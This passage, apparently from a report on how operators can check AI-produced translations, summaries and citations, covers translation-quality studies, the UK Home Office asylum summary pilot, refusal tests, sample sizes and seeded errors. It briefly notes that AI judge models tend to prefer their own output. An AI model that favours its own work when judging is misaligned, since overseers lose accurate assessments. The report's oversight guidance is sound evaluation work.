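| Who considered the transfer? | The committee | The committee |
| Did the committee approve it? | No | Yes |

The table puts the missing "not", which a word-overlap score can overlook, where a hurried reader will see it.

Ki and colleagues used AskQE and other automatic scores to accept or reject medical translations that professionals had marked for errors. AskQE's decisions matched the professionals' 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a score based on back-translation and about 60% to 64% for ordinary quality estimates. No users took part in this test. AskQE's scores also overlapped a lot, averaging 0.736 for translations with no marked error and 0.688 for those with a critical error. A single cut-off will therefore sort many translations wrongly, and AskQE's questions and answers are probably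 more useful to a reader than its score.

The method misses the same errors as back-translation. If a mistranslated "bin" comes back as "bin", both answers to "Where should you put your keys?" will be "in the bin". Ki and colleagues thought a high-quality system was unlikely to mask errors when translating back. Oksanen's experiment is a counterexample, at least for a system trained on the same kind of document.

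The same three researchers then tested the idea on people. For *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), they asked 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share with a neighbour. Half were safe and half needed a bilingual reviewer. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four aids:

| Aid | Right about safe translations | Right about unsafe translations |
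|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| An AI model's written assessment | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Without help, the participants did no better than chance on the unsafe translations. Highlighting barely helped, and one participant called it pointless to mark words without explaining what they meant. With the written assessments, participants caught nearly as many bad translations as with the question tables, but more of them abandoned correct decisions. The question tables did best on both measures, although their overall lead over back-translation was not statistically significant and they took nearly three times as long to generate.

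Even with the question tables, participants would have shared 31% of the unsafe translations. Nearly all of those contained errors that the researchers had planted, so natural errors might be easier or harder to notice. A question table may be good enough for an informal message to a neighbour, but a public notice about a deadline still needs to be checked by someone who reads the language.

### Comparing a summary with its source

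An invented diagnosis needs a different check, because the reader usually understands every word of it. A thorough reviewer splits the summary into separate claims and finds the passage in the source that supports each one. A reviewer doing this in London would have looked for "type 2 diabetes" in a letter about tonsillitis and found nothing. The reviewer then has to check the source against the summary for important omissions.

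This takes time, which the summary was supposed to save. The best-documented attempt is in the UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which describes a pilot of a tool that summarised interviews with people seeking asylum. A transcript can exceed 50 pages. Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information.

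Few operators count their faulty outputs, and fewer publish the count, so the Home Office deserves credit for doing both. But the 9% includes only the faulty summaries that the specialists caught. If they caught three-quarters of them (an invented figure), the true rate was 12%, and about one in 30 of the summaries that reached caseworkers was faulty.

The Home Office sampled cases and found no sign that the tool affected the quality of decisions. This finding covers only summaries that specialists had already checked. Caseworkers never saw the 9% of summaries that were withheld, so the pilot can't show what they would have done with them. Of the 26 users who answered the survey, 23% (probably six people) were not fully confident in the summaries they did see.

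Checking a summary could also take more time than the summary saves. Caseworkers with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, so the department loses time overall if a specialist needs more than 23 minutes to check each summary. The Home Office did not report how long the specialists took.

An easy improvement would be to link each sentence of the summary to the matching passage in the transcript. The designers left out these links to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said this was why the tool saved them so little time. A link lets a doubtful reader go straight to the linked passage, but somebody still has to read it because the link can point to the wrong place.

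Outside the pilot, it matters a great deal whether specialists keep checking every summary. In April 2026 an MP asked how the Home Office kept inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister replied in a written answer (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*) that the tool has a "Human in the Loop" and cannot decide a claim. That describes the caseworker's role, but the caseworker is also the person a faulty summary could mislead.

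### Checking references and testing with the wrong document

Software can search catalogues to confirm that each source cited in a report exists, but someone has to read a source to confirm that it supports the claim. An operator with limited time could look up every reference but read only the sources behind the main findings. At the Australian department, that would have exposed the invented books and probably the misquoted robodebt case.

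Operators can also test a summarising tool before they rely on it, by giving it documents that it should refuse:

- A blank page should produce a message that there is nothing to summarise.
- A scan too blurred to read should produce a request for a better copy.
- A sample letter with an obviously fictitious hospital should at least produce a warning.
- A letter about a different (fictitious) patient should produce an alert that the names do not match.

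The test takes an afternoon. An operator should repeat it after every update because a new version can perform worse, as GPT-5.2 did with missing charts.

A language model may well miss the last item, but an ordinary program can catch it by comparing the name, date of birth and patient number in the letter with those in the record. The comparison would also stop a sample letter, unless somebody had typed a real patient's details into it.

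### AI models as judges

Having a second AI model check the output is much cheaper than hiring a person to read it, and the model doesn't get tired. Its verdicts match an expert's more closely on some tasks than on others, sometimes even within the same study.

Oksanen used the model Clef to judge whether passages in two languages matched. On 60 Finnish pairs that Oksanen had reviewed, Clef was right about 59, while two other models were right about 55 and 51. Clef was much less dependable when Oksanen used it, along with some fixed rules, to confirm that planted errors were real. All ten of the accepted examples that Oksanen examined were valid, but so were 26 of the 30 rejected ones. Clef also missed weakened obligations when it compared back-translations with the English source. An operator who had tried Clef only on the matching task would have expected it to do better on the other two.

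Oksanen also trained a model to compare the English with the translation and report differences. It found most of the planted errors, including many that back-translation had concealed. But on real Finnish translations, most of its alerts were false, because it reacted to normal differences in wording between the languages. Reviewers who see mostly false alerts may start to ignore them.

Automatic scores agree with experts only loosely about individual sentences. In the AskQE study, the best score had a correlation of 0.265 with the professionals' ratings, using a measure called Kendall's τ. If there are no ties,

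τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

So given two translations, the score would match the professionals' choice of the better one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such scores may be more useful for comparing whole systems, because their errors on single sentences partly cancel out.

Operators most need a judge in low-resource languages, where AI judges are weakest. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual models, explains that a judge has to be at least as good in the language as the model it is judging, and that models tend to prefer their own output. It therefore judges round-trip translations, so that the judge only has to compare English with English. This avoids the weak judge but brings back the problem of errors that disappear when the text is translated back into English.

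Before using an AI judge, an operator can have an expert grade a few hundred outputs in each language and compare those grades with the judge's. If no expert is available for a language, the operator can't tell whether the judge works in it.

### How many outputs to check

A reviewer who finds no errors may simply have read too few outputs. A little mathematics shows how many are enough.

As in the formula for errors that get through, e is the share of outputs that are wrong and d the chance that the reviewer spots an error. The chance that one randomly chosen output leads to a detected error is e × d, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − e × d. If the outputs are independent, the chance of finding nothing in n of them is

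(1 − e × d)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this has to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e × d) ≤ ln(0.05). Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln(1 − e × d) reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e × d)

| Share of outputs that are wrong (e) | Perfect reader (d = 100%) | Reader who spots half (d = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
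| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

For small error rates, the number of outputs to read is close to 3 divided by e × d. One test is enough to catch a setup fault that affects every call, provided the tester notices it. If a tool makes a serious error once in a thousand outputs, catching one takes thousands of readings, and it is usually better to let software choose the risky outputs to read.

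The sample has to be random and large enough in each language. Suppose 2% of a service's outputs are in Somali, and all of those contain errors, while the rest contain none. A random sample of 149 outputs would include about three in Somali, and a reviewer who can't read Somali would pass all three. Sampling thirty outputs from each language would reveal far more.

### Testing the reviewers with seeded errors

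The only direct way to estimate d in the formula is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers report ten real errors in 1,000 outputs and catch ten of 20 planted ones, d is about 50%, and the true error rate is about 2% instead of 1%. With only 20 planted errors, though, d could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, which would put the true error rate between about 1.4% and 3.7%.

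Several features of Oksanen's design are worth copying, although the study tested software instead of people. Each passage had at most one planted error. The test set also included untouched passages and harmless rewording, which let Oksanen count false alarms as well as misses. One AI model planted the word-level errors used to train the checker and a different model planted those used to test it, so the checker could not succeed just by learning the patterns in one model's errors.

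Seeded errors carry some risks. A planted drug error that gets into a real patient's record could harm the patient, so the test should use copies of records or fictitious patients. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the wrong kind of error. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a batch with many planted errors may make reviewers look better than they are on an ordinary day. The same effect could be a reason to keep planting errors, if it keeps reviewers alert.

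In Biro's experiment, most of the 20 doctors missed each planted error. A clinic could run a small version of this test each month with a handful of fictitious notes. If it punishes people for the results, reviewers will probably learn to recognise the tests, so it is better to use the results to decide how much review the software needs.

### Letting affected people report faults

The person who depends on an output often notices a fault first, as Maya Edwards and her husband did in Washington. Collecting reports from these people costs little compared with professional review, but it requires several things that those callers and the patients in England mostly lacked. People have to know that AI produced what they are reading or hearing. They need a way to report a fault in their own language, to somebody who can read that language. Whoever receives the report has to be able to correct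 the system or switch it off.

Asylum applicants are not told when caseworkers use the AI summary tool, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, an event page from the University of London college. They therefore don't know there is a summary to check. An applicant knows better than anyone what they said in the interview, and could find a false sentence in the summary faster than a specialist could. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a paper from a digital rights campaign, called for remedies for affected applicants and an independent investigation. Showing applicants the summary in a language they read would help catch errors and make the procedure fairer, though the translation would also need checking.

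When one person reports a fault, operators should also search for it in other people's records. But they can't rely on reports alone, because someone who gets a wrong deadline in fluent Spanish has no reason to complain. Some language groups may also file no reports simply because the report form is in English.

### The cheapest check for each case

The following table matches each of the seven cases to the check that would probably have caught it with the least effort. These judgments are made in hindsight. Looking up a football match is an obvious check once you know the match never took place, but an operator choosing checks in advance would have to cover many faults that never happen. The effort estimates are rough guesses.

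| Case | Cheapest check | Cost | What the same check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish phone line, Washington | Call the Spanish option after the configuration change | Minutes | Wrong information in correct Spanish |
| Disaster-aid documents, Alaska | Ask one reader of each language to read a page before publication | A few hours, mostly to find the readers | Errors on the other pages |
| Translated Facebook post, India | Show the English to the chief minister's office before publishing it | About a minute per post | Errors in posts by people who can't read English |
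| False patient summary, London | Keep each summary out of the record until the reviewer marks it as finished | A small software change | Errors the reviewer doesn't spot |
| AI scribes, Ontario and England | Compare the drugs in each note with the prescriptions the doctor issued | A moderate software change | Missing symptoms and invented examinations |
| Invented sources, Australia | Look up 20 references chosen at random | About A$100 | Real sources that do not support the claim |
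| Nonexistent match, West Midlands | Look at either club's list of results | A minute | False claims about the disorder in Amsterdam |
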